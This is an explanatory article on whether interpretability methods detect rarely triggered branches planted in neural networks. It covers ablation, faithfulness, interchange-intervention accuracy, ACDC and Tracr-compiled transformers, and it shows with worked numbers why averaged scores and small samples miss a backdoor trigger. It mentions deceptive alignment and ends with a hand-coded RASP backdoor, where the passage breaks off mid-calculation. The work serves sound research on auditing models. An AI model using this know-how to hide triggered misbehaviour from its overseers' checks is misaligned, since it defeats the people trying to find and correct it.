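# Testing whether interpretability methods find a rarely triggered branch planted in a neural network

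## What a planted model is and how an explanation is checked against it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer neural networks. A network turns an input into an output using a very large number of values, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are right. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to a programmer's attempt to turn a complicated binary back into readable source code. The resulting explanation is a claim that certain parts of the network carry out a certain procedure.

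A planted model is a network whose builder fixed in advance the procedure it follows, or one piece of its behaviour. Researchers can therefore test an interpretability method by running it on the network and comparing the method's explanation with what the builder put in. For example, they might learn whether the method finds a part of the procedure that is used on only a tiny fraction of inputs.

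### Why ordinary networks cannot supply the answer

Interpretability researchers often state their findings as a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that they claim carries out some behaviour. Before trusting a procedure for checking circuits, we would want evidence that it can tell true circuits from false ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that such a procedure can't be validated on the networks people care about, because nobody knows their true circuits.

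The usual workaround is to use a circuit that people worked out by hand, which Gupta and colleagues describe as expensive and possibly unreliable. Researchers still do this. For example, *MechRL* (2026) trains reinforcement-learning agents to search for circuits and reports the fraction of components in published circuits that the agents recover. The argument is that people found those circuits without the agents' reward, so a match shows that the agents found the real mechanism. A match does make it unlikely that the agents merely gamed their reward, but both searches could still have missed the same mechanism. They probably would if both looked at typical inputs and the mechanism operates only on unusual ones.

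A mismatch is even harder to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that on one much-studied sentence-completion task, different search methods find different incomplete subsets of the components in the published circuit, and no single configuration recovers all of them. The methods may have missed components that belong in the circuit, or the published circuit may include too many. With a planted model, the builder could tell which of these had happened.

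### Components, circuits and ablation

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to that list:

new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that transforms the information at a single token. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. A component's activations are the values it produces on a particular input.

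The nodes of a circuit in a transformer are typically attention heads and MLPs, and the edges represent information passing from one node to another. Rai and colleagues give the example of an induction circuit, which continues repeated text using two attention heads connected by an edge. Suppose the name "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", has already occurred, and the text has just reached "D" again. The first head has recorded that "urs" came after "D" the first time. The second head uses that record to raise the score of "urs" as the next token.

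To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate it: they overwrite its activation and see how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on another input, which is called resampling. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its evaluations on resampling, which has the advantage of using only values that the component takes on some input. Circuit discovery, the automatic search for a circuit, often consists of scoring each component or connection by its effect on the output and keeping those above a threshold.

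Ablation also supplies the standard test of a finished circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how closely the output still matches that of the full network. This is faithfulness, and Mueller and colleagues compute it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is some measure of performance, C is the circuit, N the full network, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end in "Mary". Let m be the margin by which the network scores "Mary" above "John". With invented numbers: the full network has a margin of 4. With every component resampled from a sentence in which Mary does the giving, the margin is −4, because the network now favours "John". A circuit that keeps a margin of 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75.

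The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that a score above 1 means the circuit outscores the full network, while a score below 0 means it does worse than the network with everything ablated. The researchers scored 59 circuits found by edge attribution patching (EAP), a common search method, on the same kind of data used to find them, and four scored zero or less.

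Mueller and colleagues observe that people use faithfulness for two purposes: to find the parts of a network that help it do a task, and to find the parts that have any strong effect, good or bad. They split the measure into two scores, one for each purpose. Planted misbehaviour belongs to the second purpose, since a search for helpful parts would be right to leave it out. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that faithfulness can rank a worse candidate above a better one even when there is a reference circuit, which is a circuit that the evaluators treat as correct.

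### High-level models and interchange interventions

A circuit identifies where in a network a computation happens, but not what the computation is. To describe the computation, researchers propose a high-level model, which is a small, readable causal model with named variables, and match each variable to some part of the network. They then need evidence that the network's internal computation follows this model, since many different procedures can give the same outputs.

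The test is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on a base input but overwrites some of its activations with the values they take on a second input, the source. It does the same to the matching variable in the high-level model, then compares the two outputs.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The task is logical AND, so the output should be true only if both inputs are 1. The high-level model copies the first input into a variable V1 and the second into V2, then returns "V1 and V2". The network has two neurons, matched to V1 and V2. The first computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the second computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.50 times the second. The network adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1, and outputs true if the result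 is above zero.

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum minus 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four answers are correct, but the network and the high-level model disagree when V1 is swapped with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. In the high-level model, V1 becomes 1 (from the source) and V2 stays at 1 (from the base), so the output is true. In the network, the first neuron becomes 0.45 and the second stays at 0.50. Their sum minus 1 is −0.05, so the output is false.

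Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the high-level model agree. Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping either of two variables gives 32 interventions. Six of them disagree, so IIA is 81.25%. This figure requires counting an output of exactly zero as false, which affects four of the six. A network can therefore be right on every input and still not work as the high-level model describes. Here the threshold is so tight that the network depends on the small contribution each neuron takes from the "wrong" input. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on the intervention itself, and a single update raised IIA to 100% without changing the answers to the four inputs.

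### Exact and approximate causal abstraction

If every matched intervention agrees, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the condition as an equation that must hold for every intervention i in the domain under test:

τ(network after i) = high-level model after ω(i)

Here τ maps the network's state to values of the high-level variables, and ω maps an intervention on the network to the matching intervention on the high-level model. The relation holds only if there are no failures.

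When a problem is small enough, researchers can check every case. The same work sets a network's weights by hand so that it solves "hierarchical equality", a task in which the network is given two pairs of shapes and must decide whether both pairs match or neither does. The network first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 possible inputs, giving 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. The accompanying code confirms that the equation holds for all of them.

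Nobody can do this for a language model. For larger networks, researchers report approximate abstraction. Defining it requires choosing a measure of how similar two outcomes are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the results in one number. For IIA, the similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they do not, and the statistic is the average. Researchers still have to choose the distribution, which gives them a good deal of discretion over how much each input counts. An alternative in the theoretical literature takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions and so needs no distribution, but IIA is the usual measure.

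Researchers have good reasons to use the graded version. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) argues that perfect abstraction is unlikely in any network trained on a complex real-world task. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the exact relation as the strict criterion but measures IIA in practice. There are also usually too many input pairs to test them all, so researchers estimate IIA on a random sample, and a reported 100% means only that no sampled swap failed.

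Even a true score of 100% doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive-or, and found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and each fitted at several places in the network with an IIA of 1. Similarly, the builder's description of a planted model is correct, but other descriptions may pass the same tests, and a method that returns one of those is not obviously wrong. Leaving out a branch is a clearer mistake, because the explanation then predicts the wrong output on some inputs.

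### Branches and why rare ones matter

A branch is a part of the network's computation that changes the output only when the input meets a condition, called the trigger. In the simplest case, the network computes g(x) on inputs that meet the condition and f(x) on all other inputs. The trigger frequency, p, is the share of inputs that meet the condition.

A logic task in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a simple example. The correct output is "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. When A and B are both true, the output is true whatever C is. Otherwise, the output is the same as C. "A and B" can therefore be treated as a trigger with p = 1/4. The output differs from C on only half of the triggered inputs, because C is also true on the other half. The value of p depends on the inputs as well as the network. If A were true one time in a thousand,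 the same network would have p = 1/2,000.

Safety researchers worry about much smaller values of p. The standard methods for making language models safe work on behaviour. Developers use human raters' preferences to train what the model says, and testers known as red teams try to provoke bad outputs so that developers can correct them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says these methods are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training but has learned a different objective. If the condition that triggers the bad behaviour never comes up in testing, testers won't see the behaviour and developers won't know to correct it.

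Interpretability may offer a way round this, since the weights that implement a branch are in the network whether or not the trigger is present, but ablation, faithfulness scores and IIA all involve running the network on inputs. If neither the base nor the source contains the trigger, the components of an ideal branch are inactive in both runs, and swapping their activations changes nothing. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural methods miss. In their theory of abstraction, Geiger and colleagues allow that safety may call for a perfectly faithful interpretation on some kinds of input and a looser one on others. That is a sensible standard for a rare branch, but applying it requires knowing which inputs to single out, and we know that only for a planted model.

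### Three kinds of known truth

Planted models differ in how much their builders know, and this limits what an experiment on them can show.

In some planted models, the builder knows the whole algorithm. Examples are the hand-set equality network and the transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs. The builder knows what each part computes and what the network will do on any input, and so can check every detail of an explanation, including its account of a branch that almost never fires.

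In other planted models, the builder knows where the circuit is. The InterpBench models are transformers trained so that chosen components have chosen roles and the rest do not affect the answer, although training determined the individual weights. Researchers can therefore score circuit discovery directly by precision (the share of the proposed circuit that belongs to the true one) and recall (the share of the true circuit that the method found). For a rare branch, they would need to measure recall on the branch's own components, because a method could find nearly all of a large circuit and miss exactly those.

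The third kind is the closest to the safety worry but gives the researcher the least to check an explanation against. The researcher trains a language model on examples in which a certain phrase is always followed by a certain misbehaviour. The researcher knows the phrase and the misbehaviour, but not which heads and MLPs connect them, because training determined that. The researcher can therefore test whether a method identifies the phrase or predicts the misbehaviour, but if two methods propose different circuits, there is no reference circuit to decide between them.

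## How a rare branch disappears in an averaged score

Faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) are averages, so a failure on one kind of input lowers the score only in proportion to how often that input appears. If the trigger is rare enough, an explanation that leaves out the branch will score almost as well as a perfect one.

### A branch that fires once in 10,000 inputs

A hypothetical network reads twenty digits and outputs the last digit of their sum. Its builder has planted one exception, which makes the network add 1 to its answer if the input begins 7, 3, 9, 1. When every digit is equally likely, the trigger frequency is p = (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. All figures for this example, here and below, are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that the network does everything else perfectly.

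A researcher who hasn't noticed the exception proposes a high-level model that just adds up the digits. This model agrees with the network on 99.99% of inputs. In the logic task with a trigger frequency of 1/4, the branch changes the output only half the time it is triggered, but leaving it out would still lower agreement by 12.5 percentage points, which is hard to overlook.

Omitting the branch barely changes faithfulness either. Let m be the average margin by which the right digit's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong digit, and suppose m is 5 for the full network and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit without the branch still has a margin of 5 on ordinary inputs, but its margin is −5 on triggered ones, where the wrong digit scores higher. Its average margin is 5 − 10p, or 4.999, so its faithfulness is 4.999/5 = 0.9998.

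IIA tests the inside of the network, but randomly drawn pairs still rarely turn on the trigger signal. Suppose the high-level model has two variables, A for the sum of the first two digits and B for the sum of the other eighteen. The researcher matches each variable to a part of the network, draws a base and a source at random, and replaces the base's value of A with the source's. Suppose also that a single component carries the trigger signal, and is on only when the input begins 7, 3, 9, 1. This component takes its value from the source if it is in the part matched to A, and otherwise keeps its value from the base. In both cases, it is on for one pair in 10,000.

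Swaps further along in the network could mix the effects of both inputs. But if the signal turns on only when the base or the source contains the trigger, at most 1 − (1 − p)² of the pairs can disagree, which is about 2p. The high-level model without the branch therefore has an IIA of at least 99.98%.

### When a swap can assemble the trigger

The limit of 2p can fail if the network spreads the trigger over several components. Suppose one component, in the part matched to A, checks for 7, 3 in the first two places, and another, in the part matched to B, checks for 9, 1 in the next two. The network adds 1 when both are on. If the source begins with 7, 3 and the base has 9, 1 in its third and fourth places, swapping A leaves both components on, even if neither input contains the whole trigger. The network then adds 1 where the high-level model does not.

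This doesn't change the average IIA. A random source begins 7, 3 one time in 100, and a random base has 9, 1 in the right places one time in 100, so the swap assembles the trigger for one pair in 10,000 and IIA is still 99.99%. The failures do come from different pairs, though. In about 98% of them, neither input contains the trigger.

That can help a researcher who has few inputs but plenty of computing time. Out of 1,000 random inputs, about 10 begin with 7, 3 and about 10 have 9, 1 in the next two places. If the researcher tries all million ordered pairs, about 100 of the combined inputs will contain the trigger, even though there is a good chance that none of the original 1,000 does.

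The gain is larger when the digits are not independent. In a dataset where 9, 1 never follows 7, 3, the trigger frequency is zero, so ordinary testing on that data would never reveal the branch. But if each half still appears in 1% of inputs, swaps will assemble the trigger at the same rate as before. This only works if the researcher's variables happen to divide the trigger. If A were the sum of the first four digits, both components would probably sit in the part matched to A, so a swap would move them together and would not assemble the trigger.

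### How many inputs it takes to see a trigger

If each random input has a probability p = 1/10,000 of containing the trigger, the chance that n inputs contain no trigger is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 inputs, this is about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger, the researcher needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) inputs, or about 30,000. A 99% chance takes about 46,000.

Samples in circuit discovery are usually much smaller. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, uses 256 examples for discovery and another 256 for evaluation in its standard set-up. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses 100 prompts for each run of a discovery method. If these were random strings of digits fed to our network, the chance that none would trigger the branch would be about 95% for the toolkit's 512 examples and 99% for the 100 prompts. The chance might be higher for real prompts,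 since a set written for one task could exclude the trigger altogether.

Finding no disagreements in a small sample is weak evidence that there are none. If 1,000 random swaps all agree, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.3%, but that limit is thirty times the rate at which our branch fires.

The branch can go unnoticed even when the trigger appears in the sample. Trained networks rarely match a high-level model perfectly, so suppose the rest of the explanation is slightly off and IIA is 98%. About 600 of 30,000 swaps will then fail, and about 3 of those failures will be due to the branch. The score doesn't distinguish these from the other failures, so the researcher would have to go through the failures one by one and notice that these few have something in common.

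### Why circuit discovery drops the branch

Averaging affects the search for an explanation as well as the check of a finished one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that current discovery algorithms average or sum each edge's scores over all the samples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes how ACDC, a widely used algorithm, then repeatedly removes the edges with the smallest measured effect.

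Consider an edge in our network that carries the trigger signal to the output and does nothing else. On a triggered input, cutting it changes the margin from 5 to −5, an effect of 10. On any other input, cutting it changes nothing. Its average effect is therefore

p × (effect when active) = 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001.

*PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up circuit discovery with lower-precision arithmetic, reports experiments with a threshold of 0.01. If we apply that threshold to the margin, our edge would be removed because its average effect is ten times too small, although it completely controls the answer whenever it is active. An edge with an effect of 0.02 on every input would be kept, even though it never changes an answer.

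Collecting more data eventually makes this worse. With 256 examples, there is a 2.5% chance that one of them has the trigger. If one does, the edge's average over the sample is 10/256, or about 0.04, and the search keeps the edge. The chance of keeping it is greatest at 1,000 examples, where a single trigger is just enough to reach the threshold, but is still under 10%. With 30,000 examples, the researcher expects three triggers but needs thirty, so the search will almost certainly discard the edge, because a larger sample estimates the average more accurately and the true average is below the threshold.

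Some searches keep a fixed number of edges instead of using a threshold. The branch's edges are then ranked against every edge that has a slight effect on ordinary inputs, and usually rank too low to be kept. A search can also divide each input's score by the size of the network's whole effect on that input, an option that *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* mentions for other reasons. This stops inputs with large effects from dominating, but it gives every input about the same weight, so triggered inputs still contribute only a share p of the total.

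A threshold low enough to include the edge would also include all the other edges whose average effect is around 0.001, and the resulting circuit might be too large to be much use as an explanation.

### Putting a confidence interval on the score

A score on a sample is an estimate, so researchers could at least report its uncertainty. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides a way to do this for IIA, ablation scores and similar measures, and lists overlooked rare failures among the dangers of current practice.

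The method starts by making the researcher state exactly what the score is an average of. The quantity to estimate is

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input from a stated distribution, I is an intervention from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For IIA, Y is 1 when the network and the high-level model disagree, so the reported fidelity is 1 − θ.

The simplest guarantee is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities. To estimate θ to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to run

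n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests, where log is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence this is about 18,000 tests. Telling our flawed high-level model from a perfect one requires a precision of about 0.0001, and then the formula gives about 184 million. A very small network might get through these in a couple of days, at 1,000 tests a second. For a large language model the cost would be prohibitive.

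Hoeffding's inequality needs more tests than necessary here because it ignores that the tests nearly always give the same result. Asiaee instead uses a betting sequence, in which the researcher imagines, for each possible value of θ, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the researcher can discard any value against which the gambler reaches 20. The researcher can also check the results at any time and stop when they are good enough, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow. In Asiaee's experiments, the betting method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the version of Hoeffding's bound that permits the same kind of early stopping.

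The savings should be greater for a rare branch. Asiaee limits each bet to one half, so a test without a failure multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1 + θ/2, where θ is the disagreement rate to be ruled out. Ruling out a rate of 10% should take about 62 tests without a failure, and it took 64 when Asiaee compared a network with an unaltered copy of itself. By the same formula, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 60,000 tests. That is feasible in many cases, but it is far more than Asiaee needed for the claims in the paper.

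The first experiments used a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Asiaee simplified it by keeping 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then measured IIA between the original and each simplified version. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of being part of the swap, the best version with 256 units had an estimated IIA of 0.99, and 64 tests were enough to certify an IIA above 0.90. With a 50% chance, the same version scored only 0.69, and none of the simplified networks reached 0.90. The score depends heavily on which interventions the researcher samples, as well as on which inputs.

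The second set used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the store. Asiaee restored a circuit's activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name came back. A circuit of 13 attention heads recovered 97.2% and needed 102 tests to certify a recovery above 90%. A circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4% and needed 110 tests. The ten additional heads added only 0.8 percentage points. They may be redundant, but the gain would also be this small if some of them were essential for a few unusual sentences.

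Our flawed high-level model would pass the thresholds in all of these certificates. Its true IIA is at least 99.98%, so a certificate that it exceeds 95% or 99% would be correct. Asiaee says that the method certifies the chosen average but can't establish that this average measures what we want to know about the mechanism.

Asiaee also allows adaptive sampling, in which the researcher runs more of the interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweights the results to keep the estimate of θ unbiased. The method adapts only the choice of interventions and still draws base inputs at random from the original distribution, so base inputs with the trigger stay rare. For interchange interventions, the source counts as part of the intervention, so a researcher could in principle sample more sources with the trigger. In the experiments, Asiaee adapted only the choice of units to swap.

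Even a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests to show that a poor simplification scored below 0.70, compared with 88 for random sampling. Almost half of all tests failed in this case, so the sampler had many failures to learn from. With our branch, it would have none until a trigger appeared by chance. If it did find the branch, the weights would still keep the final score at about 99.99%, so the researcher would benefit only by looking at the failures themselves.

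### Programs that passed without the planted rule

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a study outside interpretability, directly tested whether real checks follow the miss probabilities above. It looked at code world models, which are programs that a language model writes to simulate an environment. A planner then uses the program to decide what to do. The usual check compares the program with the real environment on a sample of random runs and accepts the program if every step matches.

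The main experiment used a cart on a line, with a wall that stops it dead. The language model received the equations of motion and 40 random runs of 80 steps each, but the description left out the wall. Aguilar Martín could make collisions as rare as desired by moving the wall further away. The same formula as before gives the chance that all 40 runs miss the wall, with p now the share of whole runs that hit it at least once.

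| Position of wall | Share of random runs that hit it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% |

To test the formula, Aguilar Martín put a hand-written program without the wall through 300 checks of 40 runs each. The program passed 0.3% of the checks when the wall was at 4 and 66.7% when the wall was at 8. The formula had predicted 66.2% for the wall at 8, using a slightly different estimate of how often runs hit it.

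Programs written by language models followed the same pattern. Two sizes of GPT-5.4 worked from 40 independent samples with the wall at 8, and 20 of these samples happened not to include it. All 20 resulting programs lacked the wall but still passed with a perfect score on random runs in which the wall was rare. The largest reward lay beyond the wall. A planner using the true equations went the other way and earned 17.8 points on average. When the planner used a hand-written program that lacked the wall, it drove the cart into the wall in every episode and earned 0.02.

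A fresh sample helps somewhat. Aguilar Martín took 650 programs that had matched their own samples perfectly, including some whose descriptions mentioned the planted rule, and tested them on 40 new runs. Forty of the programs failed, 39 of them only where the planted rule applied. But a second sample of the same size only doubles n in (1 − p)ⁿ, so with the wall at 8, the chance that both samples miss the rule is still about 40%.

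*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), an earlier study of board games, found much the same. It used a small chess-like game and left out a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. Of 20 programs, 9 passed the check perfectly, and all 9 came from samples in which the rule never came into play. Programs like these were right on at least 98% of the positions the planner considered, yet they lost more often than they won. Aguilar Martín uses the term "dilution" for the way a few wrong positions disappear among many correct ones.

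The two studies got different results when the rule did appear in the sample. On the cart and a similar pendulum task, the GPT models recovered the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a two-dimensional region instead of a wall, none of 156 attempts recovered it. In the board game, even 54 real examples of the missing rule were not enough. The check did reject the board game programs, so the researcher would have known that something was wrong, but not what.

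This is good evidence that sampled checks miss rare rules at the rate the formula predicts, but it is not evidence about circuit discovery, because the subjects were programs that language models wrote and the check compared only their outputs. A researcher who studies a network's weights has information that these language models lacked, and might notice a branch that never fired in the sample. The check was also stricter than usual practice in interpretability. A single wrong step was enough for rejection, whereas researchers generally accept explanations with imperfect scores.

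### Scoring each branch separately

The simplest remedy is to stop averaging over the two kinds of input. For our network, the score on plain inputs breaks down as

overall agreement = (1 − p) × (agreement without the trigger) + p × (agreement with the trigger).

The high-level model without the branch agrees with the network on 100% of ordinary inputs and 0% of triggered ones. Reporting these scores separately makes the omission obvious. Anyone who knows the trigger can easily generate triggered inputs by writing 7, 3, 9, 1 and filling in the other sixteen digits at random. By Hoeffding's formula, 185 such inputs are enough to estimate agreement on the branch to within 0.1. For interchange interventions, the researcher would report separate scores for pairs with the trigger in the base, in the source, in both and in neither.

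The same applies to circuit discovery. If the search runs only on triggered inputs, the edge that carries the signal has an average effect of 10, a thousand times the threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is a precedent for searching each condition separately. It divided tokens into four bands by frequency, ran ACDC on each band and on a mixed control, and tested every circuit on every band. The circuits had different edges but worked on one another's bands, so the structural differences did not reflect different computations. The paper then trained small transformers in which a cue in the input chooses between two rules, and the same procedure did find functionally different circuits in those models. It's therefore worth testing the circuit found on ordinary inputs on triggered ones, as well as comparing its edges with those of the circuit found on triggered inputs.

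One well-chosen test can reveal a fault that thousands of random ones miss. In Aguilar Martín's board-game study, a deliberately faulty program for a game of hidden information passed 2,000 random games with no errors in 8,156 comparisons, although it lost every game it was used to play. When a game by a competent player replaced one of the random games, the check found 4 errors in 8,190 comparisons and rejected the program. Average agreement was still 99.95%. The check caught the fault because it required perfect agreement and because the competent player reached positions that exposed it.

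To know where to look for a rare branch, researchers must know its trigger, which they can count on only in a planted model. In other models, partial knowledge of the trigger would help a lot. In our example, each correct digit makes the trigger ten times as common among the remaining inputs. If a researcher correctly guessed that the input must begin with 7, then 1,000 inputs beginning with 7 would have a 63% chance of including the trigger, compared with about 10% for 1,000 ordinary inputs. Percentile and worst-case scores do not require researchers to sort inputs in advance, but researchers still have to find an input that sets off the branch.

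## Transformers compiled from a written program

One way to get a network with a known branch is to write the program first and derive the weights from it. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, does this for small transformers. It takes programs written in RASP, a language introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) and designed so that every instruction corresponds to something a transformer can do.

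### The RASP language

A RASP program works on sequences with one entry per token. It starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions (counted from 0), and builds new sequences from them.

Elementwise operations act on each position separately. For example, a program can compare each token with "x" and write 1 where they match and 0 where they don't. The MLPs in a transformer also process each position separately, so they can carry out these operations.

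A program moves information between positions with two operations, select and aggregate. Select compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet some condition. Aggregate then gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. For example, if each position selects itself and everything before it, and the values are 10, 20 and 30, then the first position gets 10, the second 15 and the third 20. An attention head does the same thing when it computes which tokens to attend to and then averages the information from them.

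Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for tasks such as sorting, counting tokens and checking that brackets balance. They used the programs to work out how many layers and heads each task needs, but they still had to train a network of that shape to get the weights.

### How Tracr turns a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) removed the training step. Tracr builds a graph of the program with one node for each operation, then lists the values that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed. It then translates each operation into its own block of weights, places each block in a later layer than the blocks it depends on, and assembles the full weight matrices.

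Each variable has its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses in any layer. Variables are categorical by default, with one direction for each possible value. The direction for the current value holds 1 and the others hold 0. A numerical variable has a single direction, which holds the number itself.

Elementwise operations become MLPs that work as lookup tables. If an operation combines two categorical variables, the first layer of the MLP identifies which pair of values is present, and the second layer writes the result for that pair. For numerical variables, the MLP divides the range into intervals and writes one output for each interval.

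Selectors become attention heads. The head gives a score of 1 to each position that the program selects and 0 to the rest, multiplies the scores by 100, and converts them exponentially into weights that add up to 1. An unselected position therefore gets about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a selected one, and the head in effect takes a plain average over the selected positions. If the program selects nothing, the head attends to a special token at the start of the sequence, because the weights must still add up to 1.

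### One program, layer by layer

The main example in the Tracr paper computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled transformer keeps 14 numbers for each token. Twelve of them encode the input, and the other two hold the variables is_x and frac_prevs. On the input "x a c x", the layers do the following:

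| Layer | What it writes | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | token and position | x, 0 | a, 1 | c, 2 | x, 3 |
| First attention | nothing | | | | |
| First MLP | is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention | frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second MLP | nothing | | | | |

Two of the layers do nothing because the architecture always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, and this program needs only one MLP layer followed by one attention layer. Anyone with the program can tell what each of the 14 numbers means and therefore exactly which connections the network uses.

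### How circuit discovery did on compiled models

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces the ACDC algorithm and tests it on two Tracr models, one compiled from the program above and one that reverses a list. ACDC works back from the output towards the input, removing edges whose average effect is below a threshold.

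Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with their adaptations of two older methods. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off. Head importance scoring estimates each component's effect from gradients. Each method can return larger or smaller circuits, so they varied its settings and plotted the share of correct edges it found against the share of incorrect edges it included. The area under this curve is 1 if the method separates the two kinds of edge perfectly, and about 0.5 if it ranks edges at random. The area can fall below 0.5, partly because they interpolated pessimistically between points.

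| Method | Fraction of "x", resampling | Fraction of "x", zeros | Reversal, resampling | Reversal, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| Head importance | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when it used zero ablation, but it did badly on both when it used resampling, which Conmy and colleagues generally preferred.

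Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the poor scores to the reference circuits. In the "fraction of x" model, one edge runs directly from the input to the attention head, which uses it only for the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, while setting the edge to zero destroys the information. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit, which is right for zero ablation but wrong for resampling. They had noticed that resampling could miss such components, and they describe scrambling the position information in the replacement inputs to avoid this, but the scores with resampling were still low.

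Miller and colleagues used reference circuits that suited resampling and adapted the two older methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly. So even when we know exactly what a network computes, the "correct" circuit depends on what we substitute for the parts left out of it.

Later methods also got perfect scores. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) recovered the reference circuits of the same two models by learning which edges to remove. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an area of 1.0 on four Tracr models, including two that sort lists.

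We can learn little about rare branches from this work. The reversal program goes through the same steps on every input, and the "fraction of x" program nearly does, so almost any sample of inputs runs the whole circuit. The sparse autoencoder paper points out that researchers cannot use negative examples to "turn off" the circuit in a compiled model with a single task. If the program had a planted branch, any input without the trigger would serve as a negative example for that branch.

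### An addition program with a planted exception

*Hand-coding backdoors in transformers with RASP*, a programming notebook, contains a RASP program with a rarely triggered branch. The program reads an addition problem such as 68357+56345 and normally gives the right answer. It also checks the first three characters, the next three and the last three. If each group contains a 7, it prints a taunting message instead.

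In this example the groups are "683", "57+" and "345". Only the second group contains a 7, so the program adds the numbers correctly. The first two digits of the second number aren't in any group, so they can't affect the trigger.

The trigger frequency for two random five-digit numbers is easy to calculate. The first digit of a number can't be 0, so the chance that the first group contains a 7 is

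1 − (8/9 × 9/10 × 9/10) = 0.28.

The second group has only two digits, so its chance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. For the last group it is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The groups are independent, which gives

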